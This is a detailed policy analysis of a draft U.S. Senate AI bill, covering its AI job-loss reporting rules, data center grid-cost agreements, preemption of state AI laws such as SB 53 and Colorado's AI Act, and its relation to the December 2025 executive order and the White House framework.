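Title II closely follows the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Their bill counts a change to a job only if it was "substantially due" to AI. It leaves out contractors and includes no penalty or right to sue.

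### A hiring freeze at an insurance company

Suppose a listed insurer employs 400 claims handlers. In January it stops hiring because it is losing customers, and the same month it starts using AI to draft letters. By the end of March, 20 handlers have left. The insurer decides not to replace them, partly because the AI has made the work faster.

It would probably have to report all 20 jobs, since AI was part of the reason for leaving them unfilled. Under the Hawley and Warner bill, it could reasonably report none, because the loss of customers was the bigger reason. A few words in the law could therefore change the official figure from 20 to zero.

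Because of the AI, the insurer also dropped a plan to create 30 new jobs for graduates. Title II's list would not include those jobs because nobody had held them. A smaller gap concerns timing. If a handler left in December and the insurer decided in January not to replace her, the list would omit her job because nobody held it during the quarter of the decision. Hawley and Warner avoid this problem by counting jobs that someone held in the previous quarter.

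The rule for layoffs is narrower than the rule for unfilled jobs. A layoff counts only if AI took over at least some of the worker's functions. If the insurer laid off 20 handlers to pay for AI in its marketing department, it would not have to count them, but it would have to count 20 jobs that it left empty for the same reason after handlers resigned. This could matter a great deal because some companies cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't do the same work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

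### Why AI job losses are hard to count

Challenger's firm publishes the best-known count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI. The monthly figure fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. The total for January to November was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site. AI's real effect on work can't have changed that quickly. The figures jump partly because they count announcements, and a single large company can announce years of cuts at once. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) notes, for example, that Procter & Gamble said in November it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

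Title II would improve on this by counting layoffs in the quarter when they happen, but it would still depend on employers' explanations. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger's count reflects the reasons companies give and doesn't independently measure what caused each cut. It also quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, who says the labor data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

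Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in layoffs. Blaming AI can make a struggling company look modern. Representative Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat who introduced a House version of the reporting bill in June 2026, said that too many companies were using AI "as cover to push workers out", according to his office's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). On an official form, however, a company may prefer not to mention AI. New York began asking employers in March 2025 whether automation had contributed to a mass layoff, and none said yes in the first months. Title II would at least make it awkward for a company to tell investors that AI had saved 5,000 salaries and then report no layoffs caused by AI to the government.

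The larger problem is that AI seems to affect hiring more than layoffs. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about an eighth of the 1.6 million layoffs that US employers made for all reasons in September 2026 alone. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists describe the layoff rate as historically low and hiring as stagnant. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend would predict, and that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

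A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compared new graduates by how exposed their college majors were to AI. For the most exposed group, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. This comparison doesn't rely on employers' stated motives, but other economic changes could explain part of the difference. The numbers required by Title II would miss most of this effect, because when a company doesn't hire a graduate, there is usually no vacant job to count. The department could use its power to request more information to ask for total staff and new hires by occupation, which would be easier to check than a company's reasons.

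"In part" will also become a weaker test as AI spreads. According to Goldman Sachs's latest figures, a quarter of US workplaces use AI, and more than half of those with over 250 employees expect to use it within six months. Once nearly every large employer uses AI, it will play some part in most staffing decisions. A recession would make this problem worse. The bank's economists expect AI to displace more workers when the economy slows, and companies would then cut staff both because sales had fallen and because software could do some of the work. Title II would count each of those layoffs in full. The department could get more useful figures by asking separately for cases where AI was the main reason and cases where it only contributed.

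The count of hires has the opposite bias. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centers has added 319,000 jobs beyond the general trend since 2022. A publicly traded builder that hires electricians for a data center arguably hires them "due, in whole or in part, to artificial intelligence". When the electricians leave after the building is finished, they don't count as AI layoffs, because AI hasn't taken over their work. The twice-yearly analysis could therefore show a net gain from jobs that had already ended.

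### Who could sue over a missing report

The draft doesn't specify whether an incomplete report is a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or whether each omitted worker is a separate violation. It also requires employers to disclose "any" effects without stating whether an employer with none must file a report, so the department might not be able to tell whether an employer that didn't file had no effects to disclose or failed to report them.

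The Labor Department or "any other person" could sue. The penalty would go to the Treasury, but a successful plaintiff would recover legal fees, which could encourage unions and advocacy groups to sue. A court would have to approve any settlement, and the settlement would have to make the employer comply, so a company couldn't just pay a plaintiff to drop the case.

The right to sue may be limited in federal court. In 1998 the Supreme Court dismissed an environmental group's suit against a steel company that had filed reports on hazardous chemicals late. The company had since filed them, and the Court held that penalties paid to the Treasury would do nothing for the group. A person suing in federal court over a jobs report that was filed late would face the same problem. A laid-off worker suing to obtain a report that was still missing would have a better chance, because the Court has sometimes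 treated the denial of legally required information as an injury. The draft also allows suits in "any court of competent jurisdiction", which may include state courts, where the federal limits on who can sue don't apply.

The bigger risk for employers would be a dispute over a report they had filed. A plaintiff could demand the emails in which managers discussed why they left a job unfilled. A cautious company might avoid that by attributing every doubtful case to AI, which would inflate the national figures.

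### Would data center owners have to pay?

Title XI covers private companies that own, operate or maintain a data center with a power demand of at least 20 megawatts, or plan to within five years. Twenty megawatts is about what 16,000 average American homes use. The title exempts data centers run by or for certain federal agencies. It applies whether or not a data center is used for AI, so a bank's computer center could qualify.

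Summaries of the title differ on whether data center operators must pay for grid upgrades. Barnes & Thornburg says the title would require operators to pay for all new power delivery upgrades and forbid them from passing the costs on to households. The firm mentions the loss of federal incentives only in connection with local hiring and training.

The bill text does not impose this duty directly. Section 1101 instructs the Secretary of Energy to make agreements in which companies promise to pay, and a company may refuse to sign. If the secretary has determined that an agreement is necessary to protect electricity customers, a company that refuses becomes ineligible for any federal incentives the secretary lists in a public notice. Title XI sets no other consequence for refusing.

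The agreements seem to be voluntary for companies, because a clause on what happens when a company refuses would make little sense if refusing were illegal. Someone could read "shall enter into" as making the agreements compulsory, but that command is addressed to the secretary.

Suppose a company plans a 300-megawatt data center that needs $200 million of new power lines. If it signs, it must pay for the lines. If it refuses, the state's utility regulator decides who pays, as it would without Title XI. The regulator might spread some of the cost over every customer's bill.

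How hard it would be to refuse depends on what the secretary can take away. A rich technology company may not need federal loans or land, but the possible losses also include "tax incentives". Current law lets businesses deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once, and losing that deduction would be very expensive for a company buying billions of dollars' worth of servers. The draft leaves unclear whether a tax rule open to all businesses counts as an incentive.

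Title XI is also weak against a company that signs an agreement and then doesn't pay. A company loses incentives for refusing to enter an agreement, but not for breaking one. The government could sue for breach of contract or write penalties into each agreement, but the title doesn't require either. The title also gives households no right to sue if their bills go up.

### The December outline and the companies' pledge

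The outline that Blackburn's office published in December was much stricter. It would have made operators responsible for the full cost of the energy and water infrastructure they needed, "with no impact on ratepayers".

The March draft instead follows the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) almost point by point. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The law firm McDermott, in *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*, describes the pledge as nonbinding and dates it to 4 March 2026, two weeks before Blackburn released her draft.

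| | December outline | Companies' pledge | Title XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Data center operators | The seven companies that signed | Private companies with data centers of 20 megawatts or more |
| Legal force | Direct duty | None | Binds only companies that sign an agreement |
| New power supply and grid upgrades | Operators pay, including for maintenance | Companies pay | Companies that sign pay |
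| Power ordered but not used | Not mentioned | Companies pay | Not mentioned |
| Water infrastructure | Operators pay | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Local hiring and training | Not mentioned | Included | Included |

Title XI could turn a voluntary pledge into an enforceable contract and extend it to companies that never signed. But it leaves out one of the pledge's most useful commitments, the seven companies' agreement to pay for power and equipment brought online for them "whether they use the electricity or not". Title XI copies the rest of that point but omits the quoted words.

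The omission matters if demand for AI is lower than expected. Suppose a utility builds a power plant for a data center that then uses only half the expected electricity. The utility still has to pay for the whole plant. If the company pays only for what it uses, the utility will try to recover the rest from other customers. Under Title XI, the company must negotiate "new, separate rate structures" with utilities and states. An agreement could include a minimum payment, but the draft doesn't require one.

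### Data centers and household bills

President Trump went further than the pledge's detailed terms in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), which states that the companies "guarantee" that their data centers will not raise household electricity costs. *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy market experts disputed this on the day of the signing.

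The evidence on electricity bills varies by place and period. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle examined state electricity prices from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, probably because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. This effect depends on the grid having spare capacity, so the finding is a poor guide to places where new data centers need new power plants and lines.

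The clearest example of the opposite effect is in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's auction. Utilities pass much of that cost on to their customers.

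Because of these auctions, household bills may rise even if data centers pay for the new equipment they need, such as power lines. When demand grows faster than supply, the auction price rises for old power plants as well as new ones, and every customer pays it. Title XI partly deals with this by having companies pay for "new or otherwise additive" power plants. But it doesn't require the plants to be running before the data center opens, and a large gas plant often takes longer to build than a data center, so prices could stay high for years until the plant is finished.

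Many voters had already made up their minds about data centers by the 2026 midterm elections, when the centers became a symbol of the rising cost of living in some local races. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against development. Some of that opposition concerned water use and jobs as well as electricity. Title XI would not address water use, and its promise of local hiring would help most during construction, since a finished data center needs few workers.

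## Which state AI laws would be overridden

Most of the draft's titles would add federal rules without removing state ones, although Senator Marsha Blackburn's office presents the draft as "one rulebook" for AI. Nothing in Title XI would override a state's pause on data center construction. The governor of Maine vetoed a bill for such a pause in April 2026, according to the news service MLex (2026).

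### What section 1701 protects

Section 1701, the draft U.S. Senate bill's general clause on state law, provides that nothing in the Act "shall preempt any generally applicable law". Examples include "a body of common law", such as judge-made negligence rules, and "a scheme of sectoral governance", such as a state's insurance code. The clause also covers statutes and regulations that "may address artificial intelligence". It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", so it takes priority even over the preemption clauses in individual titles.

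Section 1701 protects generally applicable state laws from being overridden. It does not protect laws that single out AI, but it does not override them either. To have such a law overridden, a company would need another basis, either a preemption clause in one of the bill's titles or a conflict with a federal rule. Even if Congress wrote nothing about state law, courts can find a conflict when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would seriously obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

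For example, California passed a law in 2024 that requires large generative AI companies to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems make. The law singles out AI, so section 1701 probably doesn't protect it. It would probably stand anyway, because Title XIV would only require companies to offer users a label. Title XIV doesn't forbid automatic labels, and a company can easily obey both laws. A company could still argue that Congress wanted users to decide whether to add a label.

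Unlike the draft, the 2025 moratorium would have barred state AI laws even if they didn't conflict with federal law (Hung 2026). Title III of the draft would even remove a federal limit on the states by repealing Section 230.

The priority that section 1701 gives to state law could also leave companies with conflicting obligations. For example, a state's general privacy law might forbid businesses to demand proof of age except for products such as alcohol and tobacco, while Title V would require chatbot companies to check every user's age. A company couldn't obey both, yet section 1701, read literally, would stop the federal rule from overriding the state one.

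The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A federal car safety law preserved common-law liability, but the Court still barred a negligence claim that conflicted with a federal safety standard. Section 1701 has broader wording, so a court would find it harder to reach the same result. Blackburn could avoid the problem by adding an exception for cases where it is impossible to comply with both federal and state law.

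### Children and chatbots

Title IV, which covers platforms that children use, sets a minimum standard, because section 441 lets states give minors "greater protection". A state could require platforms to turn off autoplay for everyone under 18, although Title IV protects only people under 17.

A state could also write its own duty of care and let its attorney general enforce it, because section 441 expressly allows stricter state laws. A company might argue that this evades section 419, which stops attorneys general from using a breach of the federal duty to prove a case under state law, but the state duty would not depend on the federal one.

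Ariel Fox Johnson, of the consultancy Digital Smarts Law & Policy, told Duball that this clause was unexpected (*US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*). She suggested that lawmakers may have considered a federal ceiling in this area too difficult because the states had passed many laws on children's privacy and safety while Congress had passed few.

The draft doesn't define "greater protection", and people can disagree about what protects a child. Suppose a state requires platforms to let parents read a 15-year-old's messages. The state would call this greater protection, while critics would say it endangers teenagers with abusive parents. Even if the critics were right, the law would probably survive because it doesn't conflict with Title IV, which doesn't prohibit platforms from giving parents that access.

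Title V, on chatbots, also sets a floor. Section 505 protects the enforcement of any state law that is "at least as protective of users" as the title, but doesn't specify whether a court should compare the state law with the title as a whole or rule by rule.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots is weaker than Title V in some ways and stronger in others. It lets minors use the chatbots, and it requires companies to remind them every three hours, rather than every 30 minutes as in Title V, that they are talking to AI. But it also requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while Title V gives injured people no right to sue.

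A court could reasonably find either law more protective overall. If it decided against California, the state's law would lose the protection of section 505, but a company would still have to show a conflict to escape it. That would be difficult, because a company can both give the more frequent reminders and have a suicide procedure. The main practical change is that some of California's rules for minors would matter less, because Title V would keep minors away from many of the chatbots those rules cover.

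### Product liability

Title VII, which lets people sue over defective AI, overrides state law "only where State law conflicts" with it. Section 734 contains only this rule. Unlike section 441, it does not expressly allow stricter state laws, but in most cases states could still exceed the federal minimum.

Suppose a state made AI developers pay for every injury their systems caused, whether or not the systems were defective. A developer could obey both that law and Title VII. It might still argue that Congress had deliberately required proof of a defect and that the state had undermined that choice. The word "only" makes this argument hard to win, because it suggests that Congress wanted to displace as little state law as possible.

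A more lenient state law would also remain in force, but with less effect. If a state granted immunity to developers that passed an outside safety audit, the immunity could still block claims under that state's own law. But an injured person could sue under Title VII instead, and the state's immunity would be no defense to that federal claim.

The Act's effect on state contract law is less clear. Section 721 voids terms that waive a user's rights, including rights under state law, but state contract law would enforce some of those terms. Section 734 seems to settle this conflict in favor of the federal rule, but contract law is largely common law, which section 1701 protects from everything else in the Act. A developer could therefore argue that its waiver still bars lawsuits under state law. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would leave section 721's reference to state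 law with little or no effect. The drafters could prevent this argument by making section 1701 subject to section 721.

### Digital replicas

Only Title XII has a clause that appears to stop states from going further than federal law. Section 1202 overrides state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness "in connection with a digital replica" in "an expressive work". The draft doesn't define an expressive work. Songs, films and games surely qualify. A cloned voice in a telephone scam does not, so states could regulate such scams freely. It is unclear whether an advertisement would qualify.

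The clause then makes three exceptions:

- claims over digital replicas that already existed under state statutes or common law on the day before enactment
- claims under statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas, even if a state passes them later
- claims against distributors of tools that can make replicas, if the claims existed on the day before enactment

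These exceptions preserve existing state protections but not most new ones. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn fought to protect in 2025, would remain in force. But if Tennessee created a new claim over AI-made films in 2028, Title XII would probably override it because the claim did not exist before enactment. A state with no law on replicas at enactment could later pass one only on sexual or election material.

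The December outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office had promised to "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas to create "a workable national standard", but the exceptions in the March text would preserve most of the differences between those laws. A film studio would have to follow the new federal rules and every older state law that applied to its film.

Section 1701 weakens the ceiling further. In some states, judges rather than legislators created the right to sue over the use of one's likeness. If a state court extended that right to a new kind of digital replica after enactment, the claim would be part of the common law, and section 1701 would protect it from being overridden by Title XII. A state's judges could therefore create a claim that its legislature could not. A federal court might avoid this result by giving priority to the more specific clause, but the wording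 of section 1701 weighs against that reading.

### The dispute over "generally applicable"

Section 1701 depends on the term "generally applicable," which the draft never defines. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (11 December 2025) that experts agree on very little about the term beyond the basic idea that such a law does not single out AI. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, would therefore probably not count as generally applicable.

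Two kinds of law are less clearly overridden. Some laws don't mention AI but were passed because of it. Bullock's example is the ELVIS Act, which covers the imitation of a voice by any technology. Other laws had nothing to do with AI when they were passed, but now burden it more than other technologies. Bullock found no court decisions that help much with either kind, and expects courts to disagree.

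Some lawyers seem to use the term more broadly. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Duball that section 1701 "broadly preserves all 'generally applicable' state and local AI laws". She expected rules on bias audits, automated decisions and algorithmic accountability to survive in states such as Colorado, Illinois and New York. Many of those rules apply only to AI or similar software, and are general only in that they cover its use across many industries.

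The text gives some support to the broad reading. Section 1701 protects laws that "may address artificial intelligence", so a law can't lose its protection just by mentioning AI. The December outline applied similar wording only to common law and sectoral schemes, but the March text also applies it to statutes and regulations.

But if every law about AI were generally applicable, the word "generally" would exclude nothing. The clause's two examples, common law and sectoral schemes, exist for reasons unrelated to AI and apply to it along with other things. The best reading is therefore an intermediate one, under which a civil rights act stays protected if a legislature adds a section on AI to it, but a separate act that regulates only AI is probably not protected.

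For most state laws, the choice between the broad and narrow readings of section 1701 would make no difference under the March draft. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Section 1701 protects the act only on the broad reading, but the act would survive on either reading because no title of the draft overrides it.

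The answer does matter for new laws on digital replicas. Suppose a state with no such law passes one after the bill becomes law, letting people sue over films that imitate them without permission. If the state law covers every kind of imitation, including by a human actor, section 1701 should protect it. If it covers only computer-made imitations, it singles out one technology, and Title XII would probably override it. Legislators could avoid preemption by writing a broader law, but it would restrict more speech than they wanted to.

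### The missing override for catastrophic risk

Section 4 of the December outline would have overridden state rules on how large developers of the most capable models manage catastrophic risk and replaced them with federal planning and reporting duties.

The outline would have overridden the central parts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. The outline's exception for generally applicable laws would probably not have protected them, because even on the broad reading, a law that covers only a handful of companies is hard to call general.

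In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, the law firm Jones Walker's analysis of the outline, Loring and Ryan (2026) expected states to resist. They noted that governors of both parties, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Gavin Newsom of California, had opposed federal preemption of state AI laws.

The March text drops the override of state law from Title VI, which covers federal testing of advanced AI. The title requires the Energy Department to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, but the plan doesn't have to include a recommendation about the states. Congress could still add preemption if it turned the plan into law.

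Section 1701 is the clearest remnant of the broad override in the December outline. It closely follows the outline's section 24, which limited that override. The March draft drops the override but keeps the limit, which may explain why readers assume that the draft must displace the state AI laws that section 1701 doesn't protect.

The change would affect a company that discovered a serious safety incident. SB 53 normally gives it 15 days to report the incident to California, and the RAISE Act gives it 72 hours to report to New York. Federal reporting would probably have replaced both requirements under the December outline. Under the March draft, the company would report to each state by that state's deadline and might also have to give the Energy Department information about the same model.

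Title VI could still conflict narrowly with these laws, because much of the federal testing would be classified and a state can't make a company publish classified results. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it lets developers withhold information to protect national security.

### Six state laws under the March draft

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that state legislators had retreated from broad measures, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, and were passing more targeted ones. The table describes the main rules of each law as first enacted. Narrowing a law would rarely change whether the draft overrides it, because that depends on whether the law conflicts with the draft and on the type of claim, not on how strict the law is.

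| State law | Main rules | Does section 1701 protect it? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Companies must guard against discrimination by AI in important decisions | Disputed | Not overridden |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers of the most advanced models must publish safety plans and report incidents | Probably not | Not overridden, though the December outline would have displaced most of it |
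| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | Companies must have a suicide procedure and give minors regular reminders; injured users can sue | Probably not | Not overridden unless a company can't obey both laws; section 505 may protect it |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Probably not | Not overridden, though the December outline would have displaced most of it |
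| Illinois's rules on AI in hiring (2024) | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers when they use AI | Probably, because the rules are part of the state's Human Rights Act | Not overridden |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | People can sue over unauthorized imitations of their voice or likeness | Unclear | Title XII preserves existing claims but may block new ones |

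Companies would probably look for less obvious conflicts. A developer might argue that Colorado's act makes it adjust a model's output according to race or sex, while Title XVI requires models sold to federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. This argument is weak because Title XVI only limits what agencies buy, and a developer could supply them with a separate version. The title also states that it creates no legal right enforceable against the government or "any other person".

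An employer in Illinois would have a weak argument that the bill overrides state law. Title VIII would require audits of high-risk hiring tools for political bias, while Illinois forbids discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex and age. An employer can check for both, so the federal requirement would add to its state obligations rather than replace them.

### How much preemption the draft contains

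Lawyers who advise companies mostly expect state laws to survive. Barnes & Thornburg called the draft's approach "largely permissive of state regulation" and warned clients not to assume they could end their state compliance programs. Latham & Watkins listed preemption of state law among the bill's broad effects but described it as more limited than what the White House wants. The firm advised companies to treat state AI laws as enforceable unless a federal law or court ruling clearly displaces them.

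Other accounts make the draft sound much more sweeping. Duball calls it "preemptive legislation", although Johnson and Leong, in the same article, describe how much it leaves to the states. Biometric Update headlined its article *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Loring and Ryan wrote in January that federal preemption would remove the need to follow several state systems. This overstated even the December outline, which would have overridden state laws on only two subjects, catastrophic risk and digital replicas.

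The text supports the first group. Except for new claims over digital replicas, the draft would override a state law only if it conflicted with a federal rule, and the most important state AI laws mostly don't. Companies that wanted relief from state rules would still have to follow most of them, along with a new set of federal rules.

The aim in the draft's full title, to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", doesn't fit a federal floor that states could add to. Supporters could fairly argue that a bill can set national standards and still let states make their own laws. The Alliance for a Better Future, quoted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, praised the draft for handling preemption "with care and thoughtfulness".

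Blackburn later described something much closer to a ceiling on state law. At a conference in Washington on 17 June 2026, where she took no questions, she said that a new version could appear within days and would contain "no blanket preemption". But according to MLex, she added that "States will not be able to legislate on these areas": children's online safety, protections for creators, electricity rates and job losses, and censorship and bias in AI. States would keep their power over consumer protection and other subjects.

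Her description contradicts the March text, which expressly lets states protect children more than Title IV does. She may have been describing planned changes, since pressure for broader preemption was growing that month. A bipartisan House draft proposed blocking state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House offered to support federal child safety and likeness laws in exchange for preemption (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026).

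Two state legislators at the conference objected. Melanie Sachs, who had led the effort to pause data centers in Maine, said there was "no such thing as a light touch for preemption". Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, wanted states to remain "idea beds for a good national standard". She argued that current law was not enough, citing chatbots that had helped young people harm themselves and lawsuits over biased hiring software.

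Their objections apply much more to the plan Blackburn described in June than to the draft she released in March. To carry out that plan, she would have to remove the sentence in section 441 that allows stricter state laws for minors, and the similar protection in section 505. She would also have to add preemption clauses for jobs, electricity costs and political bias, because Titles II, VIII and XI contain none.

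## The draft beside the executive order and the White House framework

Blackburn says her draft would write President Trump's December order on state AI laws into statute. Most of the order consists of instructions for attacking state laws, and the draft adopts none of them. The draft is closer to the short list of goals for Congress in the order's first section.

### What the December order does

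Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, and the government published it in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order makes it national policy to keep the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" federal framework. Trump objected that companies face 50 different sets of rules, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that some state laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. The only example he named was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

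The order gives federal officials five main tasks:

- **Lawsuits:** The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **A review of state laws:** The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify "onerous" state AI laws and pick out those the task force should look at.
- **Funding conditions:** States with laws on that list would lose part of their money from a federal broadband program. Other agencies were to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that have no such law, or that agree not to enforce it while they receive the grant.
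- **Federal standards:** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FTC was to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make a model alter truthful answers.
- **Legislation:** Two White House advisers were to write a proposal for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy.

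The order required the proposal for Congress to leave alone otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and on data centers, apart from general permitting reforms. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, though news coverage often treats them as limits on the whole order. The task force could still sue over a state's child safety law if it found legal grounds.

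### Why the order can't override state law by itself

The Constitution places federal statutes and treaties above state law, but a president's instructions to officials are neither. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum could not displace Texas law without support from Congress. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized major news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. Trump's executive order did not block states from passing these laws, and it did not affect the validity of Colorado's law.

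The order can still hurt a state indirectly, but each method depends on someone else. The task force has to persuade a judge, and a conflict with the president's policy isn't enough to do that. The task force needs a legal argument, such as a claim that the state is unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs.

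The plan for the FTC relies on the more unusual theory that a company would be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids, if a state forced it to make its model give false answers. A state law that did this would conflict with federal law, but Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, required companies to take care to prevent discrimination and did not require them to lie. An FTC policy statement also can't settle what a state law means. The FCC has a more basic problem, because Congress gave it power over communications and never clearly extended that power to AI models.

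Money may be the strongest form of pressure, since a state might drop a law to keep a grant. But the executive branch can't freely add conditions to money that Congress has already approved, and the order limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows.

Six months after the executive order, Levy reported that states were increasingly passing laws on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

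### Whether the draft codifies the order

The March draft contains no task force, list of onerous state laws, funding conditions or FCC standard. Trump described those measures as something to do "until such a national standard exists", so supporters can fairly answer that a bill that created the standard would make them unnecessary. It is fairer to judge the draft by whether it is the kind of law the order asked for.

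The draft partly matches the executive order. The order's first section calls for a framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyrights and safeguards communities. Blackburn's "4 Cs" are nearly the same list, with conservatives in place of censorship and creators in place of copyrights. The draft also keeps all three of the order's exceptions for state laws, since it lets states protect children more strictly and leaves alone their data center rules and their own use of AI.

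But under the same section, the framework "must forbid State laws that conflict" with the order's policy, and the draft mostly doesn't forbid them. Colorado's law would survive. The draft therefore keeps the order's exceptions without the general ban on conflicting state laws that made them necessary.

The draft is closer to two other Trump policies. Title XVI closely follows the July 2025 order on government AI purchases, and Title XI follows the pledge on electricity costs. Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said that the December order set the policy and that Blackburn's bill "puts that vision into action". That reasonably describes those two titles, but not the draft's treatment of state law.

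### The seven parts of the White House framework

The proposal that the order had called for came out on 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn's draft. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from a Georgetown University research center, notes that earlier White House documents on AI had mostly set out strategy, whereas this one asks Congress for specific laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a few pages of recommendations without bill text. It has seven parts:

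1. **Children:** Give parents control over privacy, screen time and content. Require age checks, which could be as simple as a parent's statement, and features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm.
2. **Communities:** Keep data centers from raising household electricity bills, speed up federal permits for them, fight AI scams, help small businesses adopt AI, and make sure national security agencies understand the most advanced models.
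3. **Creators:** Leave fair use to the courts, consider letting copyright owners bargain as a group, and consider a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas.
4. **Free speech:** Stop federal officials from pressuring AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and give people a remedy when officials do.
5. **Innovation:** Create "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI products under relaxed rules, open federal data for training, and create no new federal rulemaking body for AI.
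6. **Workers:** Add AI to existing training programs and expand federal research on how AI changes the tasks people do.
7. **Preemption:** Override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

Under the seventh part, states should not regulate the development of AI at all. They also should not unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

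The framework protects fewer state child safety laws than the order did. The order exempted "child safety protections" without conditions, while the framework preserves "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. California's law on companion chatbots is at least partly a child safety protection, but it applies only to AI, so it fits the order's exception but may not fit the framework's.

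### Agreement, silence and conflict

| Issue | December order | White House framework | March draft | How the draft compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Override state AI laws that conflict with a light federal policy | Override unduly burdensome state AI laws and all state regulation of AI development | Overrides most new claims over digital replicas in creative works; otherwise only state laws that conflict with a federal rule | Conflict with both |
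| Developer liability | Not mentioned | Avoid open-ended liability in child safety rules; limit state penalties for what users do | New federal right to sue, including strict liability | Order silent; conflict with the framework |
| Fair use | Not mentioned, though copyrights should be "respected" | Leave it to the courts | Unlicensed AI training is not fair use | Order silent; conflict with the framework |
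| Child safety | Spare state laws in any federal proposal | Parental tools, age checks, safety features | Duty of care, age checks, no AI companions for minors; stricter state laws allowed | Agreement with the order; agreement with the framework on aims, conflict on methods |
| Speech | Oppose state laws that make models alter truthful answers | Stop federal pressure on AI companies over content | Yearly political bias audits; neutrality rules for models that agencies buy | Shares the order's concern about bias; audits conflict with the framework |
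| New regulatory powers | FCC to consider a disclosure standard | No new rulemaking body | New powers for existing agencies, including compulsory testing | Order silent on testing; agreement with the framework's wording, conflict with its approach |
| Section 230 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Repeal after two years | Both silent |

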